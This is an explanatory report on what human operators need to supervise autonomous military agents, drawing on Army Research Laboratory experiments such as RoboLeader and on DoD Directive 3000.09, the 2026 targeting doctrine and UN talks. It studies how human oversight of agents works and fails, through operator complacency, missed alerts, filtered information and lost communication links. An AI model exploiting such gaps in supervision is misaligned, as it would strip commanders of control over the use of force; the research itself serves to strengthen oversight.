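# What human operators need to oversee autonomous agents in military decisions

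## What a supervisory agent is and what its operator needs

A supervisory agent is software that directs several uncrewed vehicles, or other software agents, and answers to a human operator. Armies are interested in such agents because they want fewer people to control more machines, and the US Army Research Laboratory has spent years studying what those people need to stay in charge. In one of its simulations, for example, an operator sits in a crewed vehicle that drives through a city with an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. The operator has to watch camera feeds of the streets around the convoy and click on hostile figures among civilians and friendly soldiers. Text messages also arrive from command, some of them for other units. Meanwhile, the agent manages the route. When an icon for dense fog appears on the map, the agent proposes a detour, and if the operator doesn't acknowledge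 the message within 15 seconds, the convoy continues on its original route.

The first of two experiments with this task in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) had 60 participants, most of them of student age. On each half-hour run the agent proposed six detours, two of them wrong. A careful operator could catch the wrong ones by reading messages from command about whether a hazard on the map was real or had already cleared. Once the operator acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they decided, so they were under less time pressure than they would be in a real operation.

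An agent is software that observes its surroundings, has objectives and produces or carries out courses of action to reach them. A course of action is a plan for which assets do what, where and when, such as the small detour here. This agent is supervisory because it directs the vehicles and reports to a person, the operator, who supervises it and holds authority over its decisions. Researchers use the term "mixed initiative" when the human and agent share decisions in real time and either may act first.

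Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next, with each step depending on the one before. The definition comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. In the convoy example, the operator has to notice the fog icon, understand that the fog lies across the convoy's road, and predict that the vehicles will soon enter it.

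Misuse is an operator's reliance on the agent when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting or ignoring the agent when it is right. Over three runs, each operator in the experiment had 6 opportunities for misuse (accepting a bad detour) and 12 for disuse (turning down a good one).

### The agent as a subordinate

In *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) define an autonomous agent by its role, which is subordinate to a human supervisor as a soldier is to a commander. The agent is autonomous only in that it can work out courses of action for itself. They argue that every combat system stays under ultimate human control because battlefields are uncertain and lives are at stake. They therefore warn that the term "autonomy", which a dictionary they quote defines as "not subject to control from outside", may mislead in a military setting.

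Armies encourage soldiers to show initiative as long as they understand the intent of their orders, and Barnes, Chen and Hill want something similar for software agents. An agent may swerve to avoid a collision without waiting for permission, but the operator can take back control in an emergency, for instance to keep the agent from endangering friendly troops.

The laboratory's earlier work took the same view. In *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments*, Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013) judged completely autonomous systems impractical for a crew that fights from a vehicle, because such systems would limit tactical flexibility and create safety risks. They described RoboLeader, the research agent that also manages the convoy, as a subordinate crew member concerned with the state of the robots. They set two minimum conditions for any team of humans and agents: the operator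 has the final decision, and the agent signals its intentions clearly.

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly values autonomous systems for extending what people can do and taking some of the mental load off operators, rather than for replacing them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the board used "autonomy" to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits, and stressed that human operators supervise all such systems at some level.

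The soldier comparison makes clear who is in charge, but an agent lacks much of what makes a human subordinate useful. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, call the human team only a metaphor for humans and agents working together, with the human as "senior partner". An agent works from formal representations, such as if-then rules or probabilities, and knows only a limited part of the real world. It also lacks a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others. A soldier who receives a vague order can usually guess what the officer would want. Designers have to build some substitute for that guess into the software or ensure that the agent does not need it.

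### Attention and authority

Every machine an operator supervises takes some of their time. Researchers measure this with interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with a machine, and neglect time, which is how long the machine can then go without attention. If a robot needs one minute of help and then runs alone for four, one operator could in principle serve five robots in turn. But this works only if the robots need help on schedule. Combat is volatile, as Barnes and colleagues point out, and several robots may well need the operator at once. Past some number of machines, they write, supervision becomes difficult and perhaps impossible.

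Removing the operator would solve the attention problem but create a worse one. Nobody would have authority over what the machines do, and the system would lose knowledge the software lacks, such as the political consequences of an action or a change in strategic objectives.

An experiment at the University of Central Florida, which Barnes and colleagues summarised in 2013, shows more exactly what the person contributes. Small robots moved through a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. The operator or the software had to notice a possibly significant object and stop the robot, identify the object, and choose a response under the rules of engagement, which lay down what soldiers may do in a given situation. Operators who did everything by hand noticed objects and stopped correctly 37% of the time, compared with 67% when the software handled every step and the operator could override only the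 later ones. Identifying objects and choosing responses went best when the operator identified the object and the software did the rest, but that advantage disappeared when the operator was very busy.

In this experiment, humans were better than the software at recognising things, which is a narrower skill than judgment, and the software was better at choosing the response. But the researchers had written the rules of engagement themselves, so choosing a response was probably closer to looking it up than to making the decisions a commander faces.

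A supervisory agent is meant to keep a person involved without taking up all their attention. The operator deals with one agent, which manages the machines. But an operator who no longer steers anything tends to lose track of what is going on, which human-factors researchers call being out of the loop. Using a supervisory agent evidently does not guarantee good supervision. Wright and colleagues recall that RoboLeader shortened missions in an early study but did not help operators detect more targets, and that in a later study some performance fell when the agent had the most autonomy.

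### The five requirements

In a 2017 paper, Barnes, Chen, Schaefer, Kelley, Giammanco and Hill of the US Army Research Laboratory named five things that humans and agents need in order to share decisions effectively.

1. A direct link between the operator and a supervisory agent. Without it, the operator has to manage each machine separately and runs out of attention.
2. A transparent interface, meaning one that lets the operator grasp the agent's plan, reasons, expected results and uncertainty. Without it, a bad proposal looks the same as a good one.
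3. Appropriate trust, meaning reliance that matches the agent's actual reliability. Without it, the operator accepts wrong plans or throws away right ones.
4. A cognitive architecture that can infer intent, meaning a program structure for memory, reasoning and action modelled on human thinking. Without it, the agent may follow the wording of a command and miss its purpose.
5. A common language between humans and agents. Without it, the operator cannot reliably question the agent or correct it, and the agent cannot explain itself in terms the operator understands.

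The list came out of multi-year research programmes that the laboratory ran with industry, universities and other government agencies. The six researchers reviewed the main themes of that work and drew five requirements for research from them, with recommendations on what to study next. These requirements are proposals, not law or a tested standard, whereas the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets binding rules for the operator's interface.

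The number five doesn't mean much either. In a January 2017 report, Barnes and colleagues also sorted the field into five areas, but slightly different ones. They combined transparency and trust into one area and added another for specialised controls that use gesture, voice or touch. The report opens with a notice that its findings are not an official position of the Department of the Army. It concludes that the work of combining the parts into something like a human team was "still very much in the research phase".

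The evidence for the requirements is uneven. Transparency and trust were tested in several controlled experiments with operators, while much of the work on inferring intent and on language consisted of prototypes and demonstrations. The experiments also mostly varied one or two elements at a time, so designers cannot use them to determine how much each of the five contributes, or whether an operator could manage with four. Army researchers have not settled these questions since. Report 2026-02 from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compares opaque displays with ones that show pilots the state and rationale of their automation, and examines the effects on workload, situation awareness and trust.

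### How the requirements depend on one another

Training alone would not be enough to give operators appropriate trust in the agent, as the convoy example shows. Suppose an operator knows that the agent is right two times in three. Over three runs there are 18 proposals, 12 good and 6 bad. An operator who accepts everything makes 12 correct decisions. An operator who accepts two thirds of the proposals at random, to match the agent's record, makes only 10 correct decisions on average. To beat 12, the operator needs some way of telling the bad proposals from the good ones, which a reliability figure cannot provide.

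An agent's reasons can help its operator spot bad proposals. In Wright and colleagues' first convoy experiment, operators who saw only the agent's proposals accepted 3.25 of the 6 bad detours on average, while those who also saw its reasons accepted 1.14. The reasons probably helped because operators could check them against other information. If the agent gives fog as its reason, and command has just reported that the fog has lifted, the operator can see that the agent is working from old information.

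In the second experiment, however, operators could also see on the map what hazards lay along the proposed detour, and giving them the agent's reasons had little effect on misuse. Differences between individuals mattered more. Trust depends on information, but not all of that information has to come from the agent, and an operator with a good independent view of the situation may gain less from an explanation. The direct link makes such a view harder to get because it puts the agent between the operator and the machines.

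Transparency depends on a common language. Barnes and colleagues argue that an agent has to translate its knowledge into something people understand, however it stores that knowledge. It can do this with words, but also with graphs. In IMPACT, a US military project, one operator plans the defence of a base with air, ground and naval vehicles. The agent's internal processing stays opaque, but the operator can compare the finished plans on a graph by fuel consumption, time to target and similar measures.

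A display of this kind also lets the operator check whether the agent has understood the intent. In an example from Barnes and colleagues (2019), an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the weight the agent gives to timeliness and look at the resulting plan, or suggest a drone and have the agent work out the consequences. To make either correction, the operator must be able to see what the agent was optimising, and the two must share a way of expressing "sooner".

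Some of the requirements can partly substitute for others. The more closely the agent's knowledge matches the operator's, the less the two need to communicate, which helps soldiers who must keep communication to a minimum. But the requirements can also conflict. The 2019 paper describes two paradoxes. The better an automated system performs, the more people rely on it, even when it is wrong. And the more sophisticated a machine-learning method is, the more opaque it tends to be, so operators may trust it too much because it is proficient or too little because they cannot follow it. Improving the agent's reasoning may therefore make both transparency and appropriate trust harder to achieve.

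## What military rules require of the operator's interface

The Department of Defense's binding rules for the operator's interface are in one short paragraph of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive governs how the US military designs, buys, tests and uses weapons with some autonomy. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in its current form in January 2023.

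Under that paragraph, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The aim is to let operators make informed decisions about attacking targets.

These duties cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further intervention. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

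The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles or any system that isn't a weapon, so an agent that only plans routes for unarmed vehicles would probably fall outside it. It is less clear whether the directive covers an agent that recommends targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that finds and prioritises targets for an operator, so the duties apply if the agent is part of a weapon system. They may not apply if the agent runs on a separate planning computer at a headquarters, even though the operator there could approve a bad target just as easily.

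Each military service must design its interfaces to meet these requirements. Before some autonomous weapons are fielded, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also verify that the interface meets them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles under an operator's supervision, provided they attack objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the interface requirements still apply.

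Outsiders cannot see how strictly officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. There was therefore no public example of an interface that had passed or failed that review.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

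The 2012 directive, as Barnes and colleagues quote it in their January 2017 report, set the same three interface duties but required "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback on system status. "Traceable" suggests a record that someone can follow back to its cause, while "transparent" suggests feedback the operator can understand at the time. The 2023 glossary defines neither word, so it is hard to tell whether the Pentagon meant to change the duty.

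The 2023 text adds a separate clause on technologies and data sources, which "relevant personnel" must be able to see into, audit and explain. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, connects the clause to deep learning, which has spread since 2012 and often produces systems that are hard to explain. The clause could help operators, but "relevant personnel" might equally mean engineers or testers, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an operator with a few seconds to decide.

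A larger change is that the 2023 text omits the 2012 rule on lost communications. Under that rule, if the link between an operator and a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Part of the old rule survives through the definitions. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and Scharre points out that the 2023 text requires senior review of weapons with such a mode unless another exemption covers them. The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure designers must guard against. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended must either break off or ask the operator for more input. With the link down it can't ask, so it should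 break off. Officials now have to piece this together from several clauses, whereas the 2012 text had an explicit rule for lost links. Designers also have to decide in advance what authority a machine keeps while it is cut off.

The revision also changed where the operator may be. Under the 2012 directive, a supervised autonomous weapon could defend a base without senior review only if people were at the same location. Those people had physical control of the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops that condition. The deactivation procedure therefore matters more, because a remote operator may have no other way to stop the weapon and can use the procedure only while the communications link works.

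The new wording is softer in some places and stricter in others. Testing, training and doctrine once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence". A new glossary entry defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels, not to zero. But an attack now has to stay within a geographic area as well as a period of time, and a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or targets can trigger a new review.

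Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also found no radical change and called the result inadequate. Advocates of the revision told Breaking Defense that it was valuable because it made the review a procedure officials could actually follow.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

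The interface duties fall under a general rule that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Scharre, this phrase has been central to the US position in international talks. The 2023 revision left it unchanged.

The directive doesn't define the phrase, but its other clauses show some of what it allows. A weapon that selects its own targets can be approved, so the phrase does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon. Before development begins, senior officials verify that the design allows for judgment in the military's intended "planning and employment processes".

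The directive requires a design to "allow" judgment, which means making it possible. It relies on training, rules of engagement and the law of war to make people use that judgment. Operators may not use it even when the design allows it. In the first convoy experiment, they had time to judge each detour and still accepted many of the bad ones.

A good argument for leaving the standard open is that some operators have far less time to decide than others. A ship's crew under attack by a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a building to strike may have days. Requiring approval of every target would make the ship's defences useless, and a rule loose enough for the ship would demand too little of the planner. But a standard that sets no specific requirements is easy to meet. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which sounds stronger but would also need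 a definition.

### The 2026 doctrine and memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It expects these to evolve into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

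When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The official's statement is consistent with the doctrine only for now, because the official described present practice and the chapter looks ahead. The doctrine defines a human in the loop as one who initiates the action, so a person who monitors actions that AI has initiated would no longer be in the loop. The official could still keep the promise by using "in the loop" more loosely, to mean that a person can step in, or by deciding that few decisions are critical.

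The change would put new demands on the interface. An operator who starts an action can gather information first and act when ready, but one who monitors the system has to notice what it is about to do, work out whether that is wrong and stop it in time. The directive already requires an understandable interface and suggests that it show who performs which action, but it does not require the interface to show how long the operator has left to intervene.

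The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

Those could have come from a revision of Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and orders a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AI systems in the field must be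 "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's summary, as reported in Gokmen's *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026). The summary gives no test for any of these qualities.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. On 13 August, the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) still listed the January 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*, its official index of directives. A search of news coverage up to 2 December found no revised directive. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

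The memorandum may also weaken the rules that suppliers set, because it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic, whose AI tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. If suppliers cannot set such conditions, protection of the operator's role depends more on the directive.

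### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the law of war applies to them. States have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a group of government experts adopted a final report with elements for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. The experts did not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners urged states to use the report as the basis for a treaty and negotiate it within a year.

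The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a binding treaty. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

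InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia also raised procedural objections that led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. But a state's position on a treaty is a poor guide to what it demands of its own operators. The United States, for example, opposed binding rules while it had a detailed directive of its own.

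News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, along with any that target people directly. The Pentagon's directive accepts some uncertainty about the target but limits it by requiring attacks to stay within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. It requires senior review of autonomous weapons that use lethal force against people, but does not prohibit them.

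### The directive and the five requirements

The 2023 directive turns parts of all five requirements into duties, but leaves much of each to designers.

| Requirement | Duty in the 2023 directive | Left to designers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link to a supervisory agent | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Whether to use such an agent, and how many machines one operator supervises |
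| Transparent interface | Transparent feedback on system status | Whether the operator sees reasons, expected results and uncertainty |
| Appropriate trust | Training in the system's capabilities and limitations | How to detect misuse and disuse, and how much to tolerate |
| Ability to infer intent | Attacks within the limits that commanders and operators intend | How the software obtains those limits and whether it can work out the purpose behind them |
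| Common language | An interface that trained operators readily understand | Whether operators can question the agent or correct it in their own terms |

The duty on transparency covers a system's status, which tells an operator what the system is doing but not why. A display that showed a weapon's condition and its proposed target, without reasons, could arguably satisfy it. In the first convoy experiment, operators with roughly that kind of display were much more prone to misuse than those who also saw the agent's reasons.

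The directive sets no measurable threshold for most of its important terms, including "readily understandable", "transparent", "clear", "appropriate" and "sufficient confidence". Once a commander has set limits of time and area, however, a tester can check whether the weapon stayed within them. The directive also has the under secretary for research oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy, but these would apply to the machine, and even a reliable machine can have an interface that hides its occasional mistakes.

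Testers could assess trained operators as the convoy experiments did, by counting cases of misuse and disuse. The Pentagon would still have to choose a pass mark, which should probably differ between a system that proposes routes and one that proposes targets.

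## How one agent links an operator to many machines

An operator's span of control is the number of machines or agents they can supervise effectively. Researchers who study robot teams estimate it with a formula known as fan-out:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. While it runs, the operator can help three others, so the span of control is 90/30 + 1 = 4. A full round takes 120 seconds, and the operator is busy for all of it.

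Even small delays can reduce the span of control. When a robot stops, it may have to wait while the operator finds it on the map and remembers what it was doing. If that adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the span of control drops to 90/45 + 1 = 3.

The formula also shows why a supervisory agent is attractive. If the agent works out what the robot should do and the operator needs only 10 seconds to approve it, fan-out rises to 90/10 + 1 = 10. But fan-out only counts how many machines get attention in time, so it is 10 whether the operator uses those seconds to check the proposal or just clicks "accept".

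### Why the formula fails in combat

In combat, robots seldom need attention on the regular schedule that fan-out assumes. The operator of the four robots above has no spare time, so one long interaction delays every robot after it. If jamming stops all four at once, the last one waits 90 seconds before the operator gets to it. Robots on the same mission also tend to run into the same problems, so their requests for help probably come close together. Even with a long average neglect time, a team could still overwhelm its operator during the most critical few minutes.

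Telling operators what to attend to next doesn't necessarily help. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment that gave people an optimal rule for ordering their tasks. Under enough time pressure, they couldn't follow it and used much worse rules of thumb instead. In another experiment, operators controlling several drones saw forecasts of when they would be busiest. They became absorbed in perfecting an uncertain schedule and neglected current problems.

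The measured limit on how many machines one operator can handle varies with the task. In one review of experiments where operators used ground robots to look for targets, the fan-out plateau, beyond which extra robots bring little benefit, was somewhere between four and "9+" robots. In a simulation of future Tomahawk cruise missiles, operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but their performance and situation awareness fell significantly at 16, whether the pace was slow or fast. Cummings and colleagues point out that studies of air traffic control found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft. The missile operators made only high-level decisions and steered nothing by hand, so more autonomy seems to raise the limit without removing it.

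### How RoboLeader handles a blocked street

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *RoboLeader*, explain how RoboLeader works when, for example, a street on a robot's route is blocked.

1. The agent reads each robot's position, condition and planned route from the simulator, along with the location of any blocked or hostile area.
2. It checks which routes pass through the area. For each robot affected, it picks one point before the area and another beyond it.
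3. It computes a detour between the two points that stays close to the edge of the area, then splices the detour into the old route. Staying close preserves as much of the planned reconnaissance as possible.
4. It sends the new route to the operator's screen, where the operator can approve it or substitute a different one.
5. It sends the robot its orders.

Two other events trigger the agent. If a location becomes urgent, the agent diverts robots there and plans their routes back to their original destinations. If a robot breaks down, the agent plans a route for the recovery team.

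The agent plans a route by moving, at each junction, to the neighbouring junction nearest the destination. This simple method is quick, but it can miss a shorter route that starts by heading away from the destination, so an operator who knows the streets may have good reason to change the proposed route.

The simulator also gave the agent full knowledge of detected events and of every vehicle's state, which its algorithms need. In the field, the agent would depend on sensors and radio links for this information. If a sensor missed a roadblock, the agent would propose nothing, and the operator could not tell from this whether the road was blocked or open.

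### What the agent took over and what it left

In the first RoboLeader experiment, 30 people from the Orlando area searched a simulated city for 10 insurgents and 10 improvised bombs. Some worked with the agent and others without it, and everyone did the task once with four robots and once with eight. The robots started on planned routes but could not recognise targets, so the operators had to spot the targets in the video feeds. Six events in each run required a new route. Operators without the agent had to notice each event and replan the route themselves.

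| Average result | Four robots, no agent | Four robots, with agent | Eight robots, no agent | Eight robots, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 20 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Score on five situation awareness questions | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload rating (higher is heavier) | 67 | 61 | 71 | 67 |

A supervisory agent can help one operator handle more machines only for the work it takes over. Operators with eight robots found fewer targets than those with four, and the agent barely reduced the difference. It handled the routes, but the operators still had to watch the video from every robot and were short of time to do so.

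The agent shortened missions from 23.8 minutes to 20.7 on average. Some of that reduction may have come from the agent's ability to propose sending a robot that finished early to an area nobody had searched. That feature has little to do with the operator's attention.

Other experiments found a larger benefit. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011), a review of work on robot teams, reports that automating path planning helped operators detect and locate targets. The RoboLeader result may differ because the robots already had routes. Operators without the agent had little planning to do, with only six changes to make in about half an hour.

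Operators with the agent clicked to enlarge the robots' video feeds significantly less often than operators without it. Chen and colleagues call this complacency. However, people who clicked less did not find significantly fewer targets, and missions with the agent were shorter, which left less time for clicking. The two groups also had similar situation awareness, so the experiment gave no sign that the agent had put operators out of the loop. The drop in clicking is still a concern because an operator who rarely looks at the vehicles has fewer chances to catch the agent's mistakes.

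### When the agent is wrong or stays silent

The agent in that first experiment was not designed to make mistakes. Chen and Barnes published two journal articles on RoboLeader in 2012, one on imperfect automation and one on changing tasks. The Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints both, and the laboratory's reports describe experiments on the same two subjects.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny gave operators four ground robots and a version of RoboLeader that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Its errors were mostly false alarms (recommending unneeded changes) for some operators and mostly misses (failing to recommend needed changes) for others. The type of error affected how well operators detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation.

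Misses did more damage than false alarms when operators had to find a safe route, according to a second report titled *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011). A likely reason is that a false alarm makes the operator look at the map, where the mistake may be obvious, while a miss gives them no reason to look. This is a particular weakness of the direct link, because an operator who relies on the agent for alerts has little protection against problems it doesn't detect.

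Designers shouldn't make the agent report everything, because every false alarm takes up some of the operator's time. With enough robots, those interruptions could use up the attention the agent was supposed to save. How much the agent should report depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed ambush is worse than an unnecessary detour, but operators who have sat through many unnecessary detours may start ignoring the warnings.

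### A chase with four robots

The second report also describes a harder job for the agent. Twenty-eight people (average age 21) used four ground robots to trap a truck moving through a city at about 3 miles per hour. A drone supplied the truck's position. Meanwhile, the operators had to look for insurgents in the robots' video feeds.

The agent first identified the streets that the robots could use to approach the truck or that the truck could use to escape. It calculated a path from every robot to every point where a robot could intercept the truck, then sent the closest robot to its point, then the next closest, and so on. It repeated the calculation as the truck moved. An operator doing this by hand would have to set and reset waypoints for four robots while the target kept moving, so the agent could take over much more work than in the first experiment.

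Chen and colleagues compared four arrangements for directing robots to trap a truck. When operators set every waypoint themselves, 63% succeeded. When they chose only the destinations and the agent found the routes, 96% succeeded. Adding a display showing how well the robots were closing in lowered this to 86%. The success rate was also 86% when the agent proposed both destinations and routes, and the operator could accept, change or reject them.

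The gap between 96% and 86% is about three of the 28 participants, too few to show that the display did harm or that choosing destinations by hand was best. A finer score, which measured how well the robots had boxed in the truck, was highest when the agent proposed everything. Some help from the agent was clearly much better than none. Operators also rated their workload lower with help (58 compared with 64), although the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the three assisted arrangements.

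The agent again made no significant difference to the search for insurgents. Operators found 61–64% of them under every arrangement. The researchers also warn that the slow truck made the chase fairly easy, and they suspect the agent would have helped more against a faster one.

### Differences between operators

In the first experiment, people with better spatial ability found more insurgents and more bombs, with or without the agent. The researchers measured this ability by asking participants to compare rotated cubes and work out compass directions. People with lower spatial ability seemed to get less help from the agent when looking for bombs, though this difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that dealing with the agent may have interrupted the way these operators scanned the video.

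In a later RoboLeader experiment, however, operators with low spatial ability improved as the agent took on more of the work, while those with high spatial ability did worse when the agent had the most autonomy. Setting the agent's autonomy to the level that is best on average could therefore hold back some of the best operators.

Attentional control is the ability to focus and shift attention, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. People who scored higher reported a lower workload in the first experiment. When the agent was unreliable, attentional control mattered more for side tasks, such as answering messages and watching gauges, than for finding targets or editing routes. It may also affect which kind of error an operator tolerates. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, people with low attentional control did better than others when a target-finding aid gave many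 false alarms, but worse when it missed many targets. They may have relied on the aid more, which helps when it detects most of the real targets and hurts when it misses many of them.

In the chase without the agent, 70% of frequent gamers trapped the truck, compared with 43% of infrequent gamers. Frequent gamers also had better situation awareness. But the infrequent group apparently had only seven people, three of whom succeeded, so this is thin evidence for recruiting gamers. Spatial ability and attentional control did not affect whether people trapped the truck, although spatial ability had mattered in the first experiment.

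How many robots one person can control depends on the operator and the task, so armies should be wary of fixing one ratio of robots to people. Barnes and colleagues conclude that training and decision support should suit the individual. Selecting operators by testing them might also help, but the test would have to match the work, because someone good at spotting insurgents in eight video feeds might be only average at directing a chase.

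### Three agents in place of one

IMPACT, the base-defence project, divides the supervisory work among several agents. Suppose an unknown boat appears near the shore of a naval base. The operator sets the objective, and an asset manager chooses suitable vehicles and sensors. A plan manager works out routes that get them there at the right time. The asset manager then presents the combined plan, and no vehicle moves until the operator approves it. A mission monitor then watches for vehicles that depart from the plan.

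Either the operator or the mission monitor can interrupt the mission and restart planning. The operator has authority at two points, when setting the objective and when approving the plan. In RoboLeader, by contrast, the mission already exists and the operator mostly deals with changes to it.

Splitting the work lets engineers improve the route planner without rebuilding the part that selects vehicles. It also lets the mission monitor check a plan that another agent made. Barnes and colleagues add that a network of agents can be rearranged if the mission changes or an agent stops working.

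However, mistakes may be harder to trace. If a drone arrives too late, the asset manager may have chosen a slow drone, the plan manager may have given it a poor route, or the mission monitor may have detected the delay too late. An operator who sees only the combined plan cannot easily tell which agent was at fault. Asking for a new plan may not help if the error is in information that all three agents use.

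RoboLeader and IMPACT involved different missions, vehicles and displays. Any of these could explain a difference in operators' performance, so comparing the two does not show which design is better.

### What gets lost on the way to the operator

The agent has to leave out some of what it receives, because passing on everything would leave the operator with just as much to follow. It may leave out something the operator needs.

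Military personnel tried two displays for assigning missiles to missions. They generally agreed that the one with detailed information made their workload excessive. The other summarised the same information in graphics, but they felt it did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully. Cummings and colleagues see this trade-off between workload and detail as a general difficulty with higher levels of automation.

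*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, by Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), describes a German Aerospace Center design that presents information in layers to a fighter pilot managing several drones from the cockpit. The display always shows a mission plan's expected success, the factors behind that figure and any serious problems in yellow or red. In one example, the success rate has dropped to 40%, and red icons show that the drones face high risk and may not complete their tasks. The pilot can click through to more detail on a vehicle, including its engine and weapons.

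Fighter pilots helped design this display but have not yet evaluated it. Earlier displays built on similar principles did well in simulations with airline and drone pilots. The layers let a pilot click through to the detail, but a busy pilot will probably do so only when the summary looks wrong. If the planning system has no data on an enemy missile launcher, the risk icon stays grey and the pilot has no reason to investigate.

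Filtering can also slow operators down. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) had operators search for disaster victims with several robots. Some operators saw every alarm about a faulty robot, some saw only the most important one, and some saw none. All three groups searched similar areas and found similar numbers of victims, so showing fewer alarms did not improve the search in this task. But the operators who saw every alarm were faster to notice both faults and victims who came into view.

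More alarms would not always be better, because interruptions can distract the operator. RoboLeader reports to its operator through a chat window. Cummings and colleagues review research that found scrolling text can distract people even if they never answer it, because they still have to decide whether it matters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Navy commanders valued chat for its speed but struggled to find the important information in it.

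A person in the middle can also lose information. In 1994, two US fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of the radar aircraft that controlled the airspace had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the fighter pilots never learned of it.

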